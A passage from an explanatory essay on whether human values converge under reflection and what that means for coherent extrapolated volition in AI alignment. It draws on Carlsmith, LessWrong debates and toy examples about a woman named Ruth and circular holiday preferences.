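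The argument also applies to one person at different times. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might shift her values a little. If small differences are disastrous, she should trust nobody with the future except her present self. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks that many people would create a good future if they had to, and that the danger comes largely from imagining anyone with complete power. But he says that people who expect humans to agree after reflection rely on a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

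In a note, Carlsmith considers whether people might try to avoid path-dependent conclusions when they reflect. Ruth, for example, might distrust any value that she would have lacked if her lessons had come in another order. Carlsmith calls this one more convenient guess about where reflection leads. He also observes that anyone who rejects realism has to tolerate some dependence on history, since in some possible worlds Ruth ended up caring about paperclips.

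Readers argued about this in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion. One replied that ordinary people have a great deal in common, since almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere and most people care about one another for their own sake. Another thought that the world runs mainly on self-interest and that humans were highly unlikely to converge. The first reader's point is about how people behave now, with limited power, and Carlsmith could accept that their values overlap under those conditions.

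### Stopping before the routes divide

If values diverge only at the extremes, an AI could extrapolate people's values a moderate distance and stop. A defender of this view guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable for someone about twice as intelligent as a human, with ten times as much information and time to think. If intelligence and time increased without limit, there might be no single end point. The defender compared this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many small hollows in its floor.

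How well this works depends on how far apart the routes end. Suppose Ruth's moderate routes all lead her to give strangers about half of the money, and her longest ones lead her to give between 45 and 55 per cent. Then it would hardly matter where she stopped. But in the version of the toy model where she can refuse lessons, her routes divide at the first lesson, so stopping after a moderate distance would be too late to avoid the split.

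The computer models give this reply only limited support, because many set-ups had several best positions. There is also more than one way to become "twice as intelligent". A person can improve her memory, her logic or her understanding of other people first, and one of these may affect how she uses the others.

The same defender suggested using evolutionary fitness to break ties when human values conflict, though not to the point of uncontrolled population growth. This standard at least comes from outside the dispute, but it would favour Ruth's relatives over strangers for reasons that neither of her teachers gave. She might well ask why the process that produced her mixed feelings should decide between them.

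### Whether having preferences is enough

In 2024 a sceptic on LessWrong gathered many of the objections to CEV. A defender asked why the sceptic, if they had no coherent preferences, didn't hand over all the money in their bank account. The sceptic wanted to keep the money, so the defender thought there was something to extrapolate. Someone who notices that others can exploit her and changes to prevent it becomes more coherent, even if never perfectly so. Extrapolation should therefore produce something at least as coherent as the person already is.

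The sceptic answered that this confuses the values one path of reflection ends with and the values all the paths share. Each path will end with some set of values, which may be more orderly than the ones the person began with, but the paths might share very little.

Francene's holiday preferences show that the sceptic is right about this. They are circular, and she can make them consistent by giving up any one of the three. If she gives up preferring Los Angeles to New York, she ranks New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles, which is how Carlsmith imagines she would resolve the circle. If she gives up preferring New York to San Francisco, she ranks San Francisco first, then Los Angeles, then New York. If she gives up preferring San Francisco to Los Angeles, she ranks Los Angeles first, then New York, then San Francisco. Each ranking is coherent and keeps two of her original preferences,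 but each city comes first in one ranking and last in another.

Two other LessWrong contributors doubted that anything would be left. Wei Dai thought it possible that no principled way exists to turn people's muddled wishes into a consistent goal. People dislike moral arbitrariness, and every available method may rest on a choice they can't defend. He also argued that different experiences make someone a different person with different values. An AI could not learn a person's complete preferences by watching her in many simulated lives, because living them would change those preferences.

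The commenter jbash saw no reason to assume that a coherent volition exists. Jbash thought that without a morality independent of people, there is "no particularly defensible way of resolving any real difference". The same problem applied within one person, whose volition might depend arbitrarily on the path of reflection.

These arguments show only that coherence could be missing. Every simulated Ruth who wanted the house sold and her father cared for is evidence that some of her wishes survive reflection. The defender's challenge about the bank account works for wishes like these, but not for the question of who should get the money, because the present Ruth has no settled preference on that question to extend.

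### Planning for disagreement

Recent work increasingly looks for good outcomes that do not require everyone to agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral views and act on them. They see more hope in a future where only some people do and those people bargain with others who want different things, though threats could spoil the bargains. Bargaining is better suited to disagreements between people than to those between one person's possible selves. Ruth's brother and cousin can meet and trade, but the Ruth who trained first and the Ruth who had the religious teaching first will never both exist. They can bargain only if someone simulates them and decides how much say each gets.

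According to another argument, people should act as if reflection converges, whether or not it does. If everyone's values would eventually diverge, a person has less reason to care which future comes about, because even if she began reflecting tomorrow instead of today, she might end up with very different values. On this reasoning, she should give more weight in her decisions to worlds where values converge. At best, this is a reason to plan for convergence. It isn't evidence that values do converge, and it would be a poor reason for an AI to try only one order of lessons.

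People who build AI systems can't wait for philosophers to settle the question. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* takes its title from a comment that says people have no "True Values" inside them for a machine to find. Anyone who infers a person's values has to make choices, such as what to do when she says different things at different times. The commenter who agreed most fully wanted researchers to study values cautiously, as an experimental science, and not to trust any model of them beyond the range where they had tested it.

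*Positive Alignment* and *Constructive Alignment*, both from 2026, are similarly modest, and the first explicitly does not rely on a coherent end point. If Carlsmith is right, Ruth's own choices along the way partly determine her values, and an AI that finished her reflection for her would make some of those choices itself. There may then be no end point to discover, so such plans may be more than a temporary measure until someone finds it.
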